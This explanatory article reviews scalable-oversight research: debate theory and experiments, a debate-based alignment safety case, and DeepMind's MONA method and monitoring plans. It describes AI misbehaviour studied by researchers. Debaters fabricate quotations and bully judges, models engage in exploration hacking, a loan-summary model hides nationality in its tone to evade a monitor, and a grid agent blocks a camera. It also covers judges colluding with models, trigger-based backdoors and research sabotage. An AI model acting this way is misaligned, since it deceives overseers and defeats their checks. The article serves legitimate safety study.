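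*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) paired people with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. Combining human and AI judgements gave 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the AI alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish that difference from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the deception tasks, the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was no help in finding its mistakes.

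Xu and colleagues also had the AI break each task into smaller questions and pass the uncertain ones to people. This helped with some factual questions but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI would produce questions about the gardening advice but none about whether a speaker was being deceptive, so the human raters never considered that possibility.

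The second study found much more room for people to help. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possibly unsafe plans by AI agents and possible lies by models. The majority vote of three unassisted people was right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Because their mistakes differed, someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

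No rule came close to finding those cases. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human–AI pairings. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Assistance made people worse at catching the AI's errors. One group saw three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without the AI's confidence, a design meant to prevent over-reliance. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% without assistance and 20.6% with it. Assisted raters also approved more of the unsafe plans, and accuracy on those plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The groups weren't strictly comparable, so some of these differences may have other causes, but the pattern matches what DeepMind found when it showed people a verdict and reasoning.

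Neither follow-up tested showing raters evidence without a suggested answer, which had worked best at DeepMind. Shi and colleagues still consider it a promising place to start. But it is harder to say what would count as evidence for some of their tasks, such as judging whether a model is lying about its intentions, than for a question a web page can settle, such as whether phosphorus feeds algae.

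Over-reliance on AI is harder to detect on questions of value. One argument for keeping people involved is that they can't be wrong about what people want. A reader of the December 2024 post objected that this works for easy questions but not for hard ones. People answer differently in different contexts, and may reject their own answer on reflection. The fact-checking study could measure over-reliance because three experts had already settled what was true. If the raters' own judgement is the standard, researchers have no separate answer to show when an AI has talked the raters out of a sound judgement.

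## Do the experiments test what the theorems assume?

The theorems about debate treat a person's answer to each small question as correct by definition, so nobody can talk the judge out of a sound judgement. Experimenters instead score judges against answers that others have already established, so the judges' mistakes show up in the results. Theorists could therefore use experiments to check whether this assumption and the others are harmless, but few experimenters have designed their tests for that purpose.

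### Debaters who play as well as they can

The theorems describe debaters at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy. One of the earliest experiments, in Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal, is also one of the closest to this condition. It tried debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole digit took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, searching through many possible continuations before each choice, as a chess program does. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with the debaters' pixels. But these debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and nobody can search through arguments in English as thoroughly.

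Most later debaters were prompted models, which probably weren't at equilibrium. Arnesen's team and DeepMind's team trained their debaters, which comes closer. But when a debater's reward levels off, there may still be a better strategy that training never reached. Buhl and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back better arguments. Researchers could run this check on today's models.

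Debaters that pass the check may still not be honest. When DeepMind let Bob write as much as he liked, he won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The debaters may have been getting closer to equilibrium, but in a game where long critiques sway the judge. The theorems connect equilibrium with honesty only if the judge meets their other conditions, so researchers learn little from testing the debaters unless they also test the judge.

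### A judge who is right about small things

In several of the theorems, the debate narrows to one step and the judge rules on that step alone. Kenton's judges read the whole exchange and chose between two final answers. The judge in DeepMind's 2026 training also ruled on the final answer. Judging the final answer is harder, and a wrong verdict could come from misjudging the disputed step or from judging it correctly and then drawing the wrong conclusion. Kenton and colleagues had to read transcripts to find out which had happened, and they read 24. A more direct test would collect disputed steps from many debates, show each one to a judge without the rest of the debate, and count the mistakes.

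The kind of mistake a judge makes matters as well as the number. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over the course of training, so they worry only about systematic ones. If a judge gets 30% of disputes wrong at random, an honest debater still wins 70% of them, and training favours honesty. A second judge might get only 5% wrong, but these could be all the cases in which the dishonest debater cites a famous expert. Training would then reinforce that tactic until most debates included it. The second judge would do better in a one-off test but would be much worse to train against. Most experiments report only overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic.

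In 2019, Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate might help only judges above some threshold of ability, because a judge must at least be able to recognise the better argument in its simplest form. Stronger debaters should bring a judge above the threshold closer to the truth, but they may only become better at misleading one below it. They left open whether people are above the threshold, and proposed experiments in which people would play the AI's part as well as the judge's, so that researchers wouldn't have to wait for capable AI.

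Later results are compatible with a threshold but don't show where it is. Debates that helped stronger judges did not help Gemma 7B. In Carro's study, people improved after a debate but Claude Sonnet 4 didn't, although it had known far more of the answers beforehand. General knowledge alone therefore probably doesn't put a judge above the threshold. It may matter more whether a judge will change its verdict when shown an error, which DeepMind suspected its 2026 judge would not readily do.

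### Claims that break into steps

The theorems also need a task that somebody can divide into steps or subclaims, which is how a judge is supposed to reach beyond their own ability. Most experimenters instead used questions with two possible answers and had the debaters write a few paragraphs about each, which didn't require dividing anything. Kenton and colleagues found that one round worked about as well as three, which isn't surprising if the whole dispute fits into one message. The two-answer format also helps the judge by guaranteeing that one of the answers is right, and no real overseer would have that guarantee.

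Researchers who did ask for smaller pieces had mostly poor results. Barnes and Christiano encountered obfuscated arguments, Guan and Hou's small models wrote irrelevant subclaims, Alice did worse when DeepMind made her number her steps, and the AI in Xu's study never asked whether anyone was being deceptive. These failures have different causes, and better models may avoid some of them, but dividing a task well is a skill in itself, which the theorems take for granted.

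Some knowledge may not divide at all. Buhl and colleagues point out that an AI might know certain truths only through rules of thumb it learned from many examples. Research taste is probably one such case. An experienced scientist can correctly sense that a project will fail without being able to give a chain of reasons. An AI could perhaps translate such knowledge into an explicit argument, but the argument might be enormous.

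Amplified oversight is supposed to take all of the AI's reasons into account, but the judge in a debate hears only the reasons that a debater can put into words. If the AI has good hunches that it can't explain, leaving them out makes it somewhat less useful. If a bad hunch influenced the answer, the debaters may argue only about other reasons, and then the judge will never learn of the hunch.

Buhl and colleagues are more worried about the opposite case, in which a debater builds a convincing step-by-step argument for something false. A debater might change the meaning of a term, such as "the iceberg", between steps, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. Cross-examination can defend against this, but neither prover-estimator debate nor any of Kenton's six protocols includes it. Buhl and colleagues hope later protocols will combine cross-examination with prover-estimator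 debate.

### Imitating a gap that doesn't exist yet

The judge in the theorems is reliable about each step but unable to complete the whole task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a person gets each one right 99% of the time. Working alone, they would finish without a mistake only 37% of the time. Debate is supposed to raise that to 99% by having two good debaters bring them the single step in dispute.

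Neither of the usual ways of imitating the capability gap produces such a judge. One is to hide a text from the judge, as Michael and colleagues did, but this doesn't weaken the judge's ability to reason. The overseer of a superhuman AI might have all the relevant text and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

The other way is to use a weak model as the judge. Such a model can't do the whole task, but it may also be unable to judge a single step. If it judges only 80% of steps correctly, even perfect debaters can't raise its accuracy above 80% by showing it a single step, and they may learn to fight over the steps it gets wrong. When debate fails with this judge, we learn little about whether it would fail with a competent person. DeepMind's deliberately weakened judge of 2026 has the same drawback, although researchers could at least adjust how weak it was.

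Barnes and Christiano's physics debates probably had the judges closest to those the theorems assume: crowd workers who could follow an argument but probably couldn't find the answer themselves. Irving also singles out these experiments for holding debate to a higher standard of success than some later experiments did. Both features may help explain why these were the experiments that uncovered obfuscated arguments.

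Even that design needs somebody who knows the physics. Experimenters can always find a judge who lacks an idea that the debaters have, but to score the verdicts they need a person or a program that already has that idea. They can avoid this problem for one kind of gap by setting long tasks with short deadlines, which would imitate the overlong legal contract. Imitating a case like Move 37, whose strength even experts didn't see, is much harder. A game of Go ends in a score, but a strange but brilliant research proposal has none, or none that arrives soon enough to be useful.

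### What a complete argument would need

The UK AI Security Institute has produced something close to the checklist of assumptions that DeepMind's 2025 plan lacks. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described the institute's approach as "a sort of middle ground" between relying on tests alone, which can't cover every case in advance, and proving that a particular trained model will never misbehave, which seems too hard. In this approach, theorists prove that a training game has only honest equilibria and experimenters gather evidence that training has reached one, but neither result establishes much without the other.

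In May 2025, Buhl, Pfau, Irving and Benjamin Hilton worked this out in detail as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen was developing at DeepMind. They imagine a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

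One copy of the AI discusses ideas with the staff but can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. The staff send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take a person a week or two, and it returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

The argument that this is safe has four main claims. The table breaks them into parts and shows how well each part is supported, taking into account the theorems and experiments published since.

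| Main claim | What it requires | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The AI plays debate well | Debaters with realistic computing power could play at equilibrium | Proof, if each claim has few subclaims |
| | Training has levelled off | Evidence, which developers can collect from the training run |
| | Training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time | Weak evidence from simpler games |
| | The AI isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more | Neither |
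| Good play implies mostly correct answers | Debate gives nearly the same results as an exhaustive debate would | Proof, for stable arguments |
| | Most real questions have stable arguments | Neither |
| | An exhaustive debate would reach the truth | Informal arguments only |
| | Human judges make few systematic mistakes | Evidence, some of it discouraging |
| | The AI that stands in for the judges imitates them faithfully | Neither, though there are ideas for tests |
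| Honesty persists in deployment | Continued training corrects any drift | A theoretical bound, if the reward is perfect |
| The setting tolerates some errors | The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | Neither, beyond a plausible argument |

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could currently make a strong case along these lines, though they are hopeful about filling the gaps. They would also combine such a case with independent arguments, such as ones based on tests that tempt a model to misbehave. Professional safety-case writers may ask for more. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies methods from safety assurance, finds significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have written so far.

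The most serious gap is in the first claim. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so a model could resist being changed by avoiding certain behaviours. It might, for example, never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from finding out about it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. To rule it out, developers need evidence that no untried strategy would earn the model much more reward. One idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much reward was available. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will also need new methods for looking inside the model.

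They prefer this problem to the more familiar one of detecting a scheming AI because researchers don't have to define scheming, only ask whether the model is passing up reward. But they admit it is mostly a hunch that exploration hacking is the main thing that could go wrong at this point. The guarantee would also be much less useful if the reward were flawed, because a model that explored thoroughly would find more of the judge's weaknesses.

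### Comparing debate with an exhaustive debate

Nobody can check a superhuman AI's answers directly, so for the second claim Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary process that makes every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule at the end of each line of argument. If a real debate gives nearly the same result as the imaginary process, and that process is reliable, then the real debate is reliable too.

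Irving likes this division because it separates protocol failures, which are a problem for theorists, from systematic human bias, which even a perfect protocol would reproduce.

Theorists have made good progress on the first of these. The second depends on human judges, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest running trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare the verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well there might do badly elsewhere. On questions without known answers, researchers could look for known biases but might miss others. Nobody has worked out how much systematic error is too much. Jain's finding that raters defer to an AI's verdict is relevant here, though it isn't about debate.

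### After training ends

The case for lasting honesty, the simplest of the four, is that the company never stops training. Every answer and action in the data centre goes to debate, and the company periodically updates the AI on the results. For the ideal case of a perfect reward, Buhl and colleagues cite a bound on the AI's total loss compared with an aligned system. The bound is proportional to the worst loss that one decision can cause, the time between updates, and the square root of the number of decisions. Four times as many decisions would therefore only double the bound, and updating twice as often would halve it. None of this helps if a single decision could be catastrophic, so they restrict the case to a setting where it supposedly can't.

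As an extra check, they debate the finished research paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. Suppose a false paper has a 20% chance of passing one debate. If the debates are independent, it has a 0.03% chance of passing five. A sound paper that passes each debate 95% of the time would pass all five 77% of the time, which is tolerable. But repeating the debate doesn't help if the false paper passes because of a mistake the judge always makes.

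An AI that wanted to do harm would look for such mistakes. If it takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% are bad, there are ten bad actions. Ten random blunders in a sealed data centre are probably harmless, but ten that the AI chose to work together, where it knew the judge couldn't see the problem, might not be. So besides the error rate, the company needs to know the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome.

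Pfau raises a subtler version, in which no single answer is wrong. An AI adviser might make only reasonable suggestions and still steer its users away from research it would prefer they not pursue. Debating each suggestion wouldn't reveal this, since each is defensible. His team would like a training game that doesn't exist yet, one where the AI's choice among equally good answers would pass a range of tests for randomness, so that the AI couldn't use that choice to pursue its own aim.

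Debate had disappointing results in an early test on the task for which Buhl and colleagues would use it. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026), AI judges had to tell genuine research code from code that somebody had subtly sabotaged. Debate gave them little or no advantage over a judge working alone. Sending many AI agents to look for different, narrowly defined kinds of sabotage seemed to work better, by about 0.09 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, but the difference was within the noise. The work is still in progress, so it shouldn't count for much.

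### Does debate assume honest debaters?

In a public discussion of DeepMind's 2025 plan, one critic objected that amplified oversight assumes developers can give a debater the goal of finding the truth. If they could do that, they would hardly need debates. Rohin Shah called this description "wildly inaccurate". He replied that the debaters only have to be capable and try to win, because the rules are meant to make honesty the winning strategy.

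Shah conceded that the theorems often show that honesty is always a winning move, but not that it is the only one. Shah also conceded that what debaters do at equilibrium clearly differs from what reinforcement learning finds.

The first concession matters because when Alice's claim is true and she defends it perfectly, Bob loses whatever he does, so a made-up objection leaves him no worse off than an honest admission. By the end of training, DeepMind's Bob rarely conceded anything, and in one experiment he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Since one model plays both roles, the habit of inventing things could conceivably carry over to the answers that developers keep. Prover-estimator debate improves on this for Alice, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues also limit the reward she can get for a wrong answer. No theorem removes the second concession, and the evidence on it comes from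 a few training runs in which answers improved while some debaters learned to bully the judge.

Shah agreed that debate assumes a judge who wants the truth, but didn't think this was a terrible assumption. The critic accepted it for human judges but not for AI ones. One suggestion in DeepMind's plan is to use the previous generation of AI, once it is aligned, to judge the next. The critic replied that no existing model is fully aligned, so each generation would be at most as well aligned as the one before, and probably less so. Shah thought alignment could either improve or worsen between generations, because a more capable model is also better at finding the situations in which it would misbehave, and developers could then train its successor on them.

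Neither Shah nor the critic offered evidence, and experiments with a single fixed judge can't provide any. Engels and colleagues' estimates for chains of overseers somewhat support the critic, because oversight must succeed at every step, but they don't include the kind of improvement between generations that Shah has in mind. Researchers could study this directly by passing a known fault through several generations of small models and measuring whether it grows or shrinks.

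The two disagreed mainly about whether training on human feedback works today. The critic thought that it only hides the problems, and that amplified oversight adds complications to a method that has already failed. Shah said that it does work. If he is right, the main danger is that people will stop being able to judge the outputs, and better judging is the natural remedy. If the critic is right, even training on accurate feedback would not make models aim for what people want, and better judging wouldn't fix that. DeepMind distinguishes specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation, which allows for both problems, but it promises a remedy only for the first.

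### Yudkowsky and Irving

Some critics doubt that anyone could fill these gaps in time. In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman AI is more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions, or of any much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then talked about how Resolution, Irving's new organisation, hopes to make a difference, and discussed scalable oversight in depth.

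Their disagreement affects how to use a list like the safety case sketch. Irving, who helped write it, treats its gaps as research problems that many people can work on at once. Someone with Yudkowsky's view of institutions would see the same gaps as reasons not to build the system. The sketch doesn't settle which reading is right, but a reliable test for exploration hacking, or a failure to find one after a serious attempt, would give both of them useful evidence.

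## What does DeepMind rely on where oversight falls short?

Debate needs a judge who can recognise a flaw once somebody points it out. A sufficiently capable model might find bad strategies that no judge would recognise, even with help. DeepMind's training method for that case, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), removes the model's incentive to learn such strategies. DeepMind also plans defences that should still work if training fails.

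*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares human understanding to a spotlight on the strategies that experts can follow. Amplified oversight is meant to widen the spotlight, while MONA is meant to keep the model inside it. Shah and Farquhar list MONA under amplified oversight in their July 2026 update, although it limits the model rather than strengthening the overseer. The 2025 plan had instead listed it among design choices that make an AI safer but somewhat reduce its performance.

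### Rewarding each step separately

Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then the program itself, and gets reward for each test the program passes. It can cheat by writing correct tests that are too easy. Farquhar and colleagues call this a multi-step reward hack because it needs at least two actions, and neither gains the extra reward without the other. Telling a user what they want to hear is a single-step hack because it needs only one action.

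Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages multi-step hacks because it gives early actions credit for later rewards. If s is the situation, a the action and r the reward, training looks for the action at step i that maximises, on average,

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

where γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA drops the later rewards and maximises

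rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training optimizes only one step ahead, but because the forecast covers later steps, the model can still learn long plans if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

One programming problem in the team's experiments asks whether a triangle is isosceles. The model could write ten correct tests in which every triangle is isosceles, and a program that always answers "yes" would pass them all. The model can earn up to 0.1 for the tests and up to 1 for the program. Suppose its honest attempt at the program would pass 60% of a more varied set of tests (an invented figure).

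| | Varied tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing these tests, ordinary training | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Credit for writing these tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training therefore teaches the model to write easy tests. MONA gives it no reason to prefer them, even though the overseer in this example never notices they are easy. Shah and colleagues add that an overseer who judged the tests by their usefulness would probably favour the varied ones, even without suspecting a trick.

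Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this using causal diagrams. A model has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, the reward that training counts. Ordinary training gives the model an incentive to control every later situation and reward that its action can affect, while MONA limits this incentive to the current step. But the overseer's approval is part of the current step, so the model still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about whether its action is a good idea.

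### Three places to cheat

The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

The programming task used Gemini 1.5 Flash. Another copy of the model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model earned high rewards but then did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on the good tests. The original model could already solve most such problems, so the team had to tell it that it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected what it learned.

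In the second setting, the model summarised an invented loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team had set up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the team changed her nationality to English and nothing else, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA scored about as high as it could without using nationality, and changing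 the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

The monitor seems to have made little difference to whether the model hid what it was doing. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden signal. The team thinks the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The reward for accurate decisions gave it the incentive to pass the information on.

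The third setting was a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The model was supposed to push one block into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. Each block earned 1 point and each move lost 0.01, so a second block was worth up to 100 extra moves. When it planned far enough ahead, the model learned to block the camera's view and push in both blocks. With MONA and a good forecast, it pushed in only one. When the team added errors to the forecast, the model had to plan further ahead to complete the task at all, but even with large errors there was a planning horizon at which it did well without cheating.

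In a further experiment, which the team left out of the main results, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach them a hack: taking turns winning at very low prices. The models tried various ways of coordinating, including opening bids that secretly revealed how much they could pay, but eventually went back to competing. Since ordinary training didn't produce the hack, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

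These experiments show that MONA can prevent hacks that the team deliberately made available, but not how often such hacks would arise in ordinary work. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the only successful test with longer sequences was on the grid.

### Why the forecast must not use results

MONA protects against multi-step hacks only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on what happens next. The team tested a plausible shortcut on the loan task by replacing the forecast with a trial run. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the team rewarded the summary according to the result. The model again learned to hide a signal in its summaries, using a tone that led the fixed copy to the profitable decision.

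Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options between a pure forecast and ordinary training. The safest is to approve an action only if the overseer could complete the task from that point. This rule is very restrictive, because people can often see that a plan is good without being able to carry it out. The team therefore expects that overseers should usually forecast how useful an action will be if the model continues, without seeing what it does next.

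Overseers could also consult better forecasters, such as a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. But traders might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly bet on a high reward without telling anyone that the model was cheating. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the real result and rewards the model for it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

Nobody has established how much dependence on results is safe in a realistic task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid experiment, starts from this question.

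### What MONA gives up

An overseer can find a brilliant strategy as strange as a disastrous one, and MONA discourages both. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, for a program trained with MONA to learn AlphaGo's Move 37.

MONA doesn't limit the model to copying people. Suppose the overseer can accurately predict how well an expert would do from any position. If the model chooses the action that leaves the expert best placed, it will do at least as well as the expert, and often better. With perfect forecasts of the best possible play, MONA would lose no performance. Debate could improve the overseer's forecasts, so MONA and debate are partly complementary.

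MONA also needs amplified oversight to deal with single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could cheat in its second step alone by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. Someone has to inspect the program to catch this. Developers also have to choose steps that are small enough to evaluate and too small for the model to do anything unacceptably dangerous in a single step, which could be a severe constraint for a very capable model.

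Even with small steps, MONA removes an incentive without guaranteeing good behaviour. A model might stumble on the first half of a hack because that half looks useful by itself, or it might have picked up a tendency to cheat elsewhere. Shah and colleagues also point out that it is hard to collect evidence of MONA's benefit for a safety case, because MONA is most valuable where nobody would have noticed the problem.

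In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and preferred better monitoring. Shah was somewhat more open to it when he spoke to 80,000 Hours that December. Companies had begun to train models on longer tasks, and he thought MONA could plausibly be useful if multi-step hacking became a big problem. He guessed that it might even improve current models, but made clear that this was speculation and that the paper hadn't tested it. Ordinary training relies on one final reward to determine which of many actions helped, whereas an overseer can praise the tests and criticise the program. However, people would have to supply many more ratings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, includes MONA among the remedies for deception by AI agents.

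### How much of the plan rests on amplified oversight?

Amplified oversight is central to the 2025 plan, but its verdicts take so many resources to produce that developers would apply it directly to only a small share of what a model does. Shah and colleagues would use the verdicts to train or check judge models that need fewer resources and could then rate many more outputs.

A cheap judge should pass a case up when it is unsure. Amplified oversight doesn't have this option, because it has to produce the final verdict. If a cheap judge were unsure about 1% of a million outputs, and a better judge were unsure about 1% of those, only 100 would need a full debate. (These rates are invented.)

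However, a judge can be confidently wrong, as Jain's AI fact-checker was in about half of its mistakes, and then nobody escalates the case. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty. They also note that a misaligned model may know that a judge is watching and adapt its behaviour, a problem that standard methods for estimating uncertainty don't have to face.

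The judge might also be misaligned and deliberately ignore bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues think testing is especially useful here, because to protect a certain kind of behaviour, a judge has to ignore it nearly every time. Reporting even half the cases would probably be enough to expose the behaviour or train it away. Developers could make slightly altered copies of real outputs that contain known faults and check whether the judge reports them. This test fails if the judge and the model it evaluates can coordinate on a signal that the test cases don't contain. To make that harder, developers can reword the outputs and remove irrelevant details before the judge sees them.

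Even if overseers judged typical cases well, a model could still fail in rare ones. For example, it might misbehave only after seeing the factors of a huge number such as RSA-2048. Anyone could check the factors by multiplying them, but developers couldn't find them to use in training. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers might instead produce the internal activity the model would have if it believed it had seen the factors, and train it to behave well in that state. The developers would have to avoid accidentally making the model believe that they wanted the bad behaviour.

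Shah and colleagues also recommend keeping some methods out of training so that developers can use them to check the result. A model that stops misbehaving in front of a judge it was trained against may have improved, or it may have learned what that judge misses.

DeepMind's second line of defence assumes that a model may still be misaligned and tries to limit the harm by monitoring it and restricting what it can do. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the company's medium-term case for Gemini's safety would probably rest on this. A failure of amplified oversight would therefore not make the whole plan fail. But the plan also uses amplified oversight for the hardest cases that monitoring turns up, so a systematic bias in human judges could distort both the judgments used to train the model and those meant to catch what training missed.

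### Working on the current Gemini

Deep Alignment is a newer area of the AGI safety team's work in the "midgame" that Shah and Farquhar described in July 2026. Its researchers look for improvements to current Gemini models that are likely to carry over to later ones, and work with the Gemini teams to put the improvements into production.

Shah and Farquhar give two reasons besides the hope that such progress will transfer. The first is that early choices may have lasting effects on later models, as they may have had on whether people can read a model's written reasoning. The second is that a Gemini model may itself drive AI research in the near future, in which case that model itself has to be aligned. In December 2025, Shah thought AI might take about a decade to match human AI researchers, so the team is preparing for a faster future than he considered most likely.

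The published work in this area is very different from debate theory. One study examines how the stages of training after text prediction affect Gemini's safety, and another examines why simple filters on the training examples fail. Shah and Farquhar also describe experiments that try to give models good traits by training them on artificial documents.

This work is in some tension with Shah's view that success with today's models is weak evidence about superhuman ones. But Deep Alignment targets nearer-term models, those that can substantially speed up AI research. If those models are aligned, they could help align superhuman ones. If the methods stop working before models reach that level, the team will have spent effort that could have gone into approaches meant for much stronger systems.

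Shah said in the interview that the team had come to need implementation more than new ideas. A company has to produce one set of model weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, from following instructions to speaking several languages. A set of training examples that fixes a safety problem, for instance, may be unusable because it unexpectedly damages an unrelated ability. Over the previous year or two, the team had therefore increasingly looked for people who would take an obvious improvement and get it into the product.

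### Is the company willing to pay?

If the team already knows many ways to make Gemini safer, its main constraint may be how much Google's leaders are willing to devote to safety. A larger share of the engineers, computing power and time before each release would then help more than better plans.

Some of what Shah told 80,000 Hours supports this criticism. His team can advise against releasing a model, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule it. Shah said the company could do many things to improve safety, but only a few at a time. He also said that his team was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI, and that launch schedules limited how long it could spend on safety tests before a release.

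Shah does not see the safety team and the company as adversaries. He advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic, or more accurately as well motivated but overloaded. DeepMind was funding an AGI safety team well before he joined, though nobody had forced it to. When he has a concern, he takes it to Anca Dragan, who co-leads the stage of Gemini's training that follows text prediction and can recommend against a launch. He says a proposal is most likely to succeed if it solves a problem the company cares about and clearly doesn't interfere with the company's other requirements.

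This is also the best argument for a plan made of many practical layers. Shah advises outside researchers to try the simplest method first and to measure how much computing power and organisational effort it takes and how much delay it adds. New training data, tests and monitors are fairly easy for a company to adopt. A method that needs several teams to change their parts of the system at once is much harder to adopt, however good its theory is. Debate does reasonably well by this standard, because it makes training more expensive but doesn't make users wait longer. MONA does worse, because someone has to forecast the value of every step.

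Both sides accept that safety work has to compete for a limited number of changes to each model, but they disagree about whether leadership could raise the limit. More engineers and longer release schedules would probably help, so the shortage is partly a matter of priorities. But even with more money and staff, one change to a model would still affect everything else, and developers couldn't fully test a change whose side effects nobody anticipated.

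Outsiders can't easily check whether the company is doing enough on safety. In the interview, Wiblin raised the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint that the threshold for calling a model dangerous seems to rise with each release. Shah replied that researchers learn from better models which dangers to test for, and so improve the tests, but he conceded that this is hard to distinguish from moving the goalposts.

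Shah doesn't think public promises would solve the problem, because companies can drop them and the best course of action changes. A few years ago, for example, some researchers wanted to include more alignment research in training data. Many would now remove it, partly so that a misaligned model knows less about the defences against it. Shah would rather have independent auditors with detailed access to the companies.

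A company's willingness to make sacrifices matters most for methods that make a model less capable. A company can adopt an inexpensive monitor without giving up much, but if MONA lowered performance, a company that used it alone could fall behind its rivals. Shah generally prefers industry standards to action by one company for this reason. He guesses that MONA improves current models. If he is right, adopting it would be little evidence that a company is willing to make sacrifices. Shah and Farquhar don't report using MONA in Gemini.
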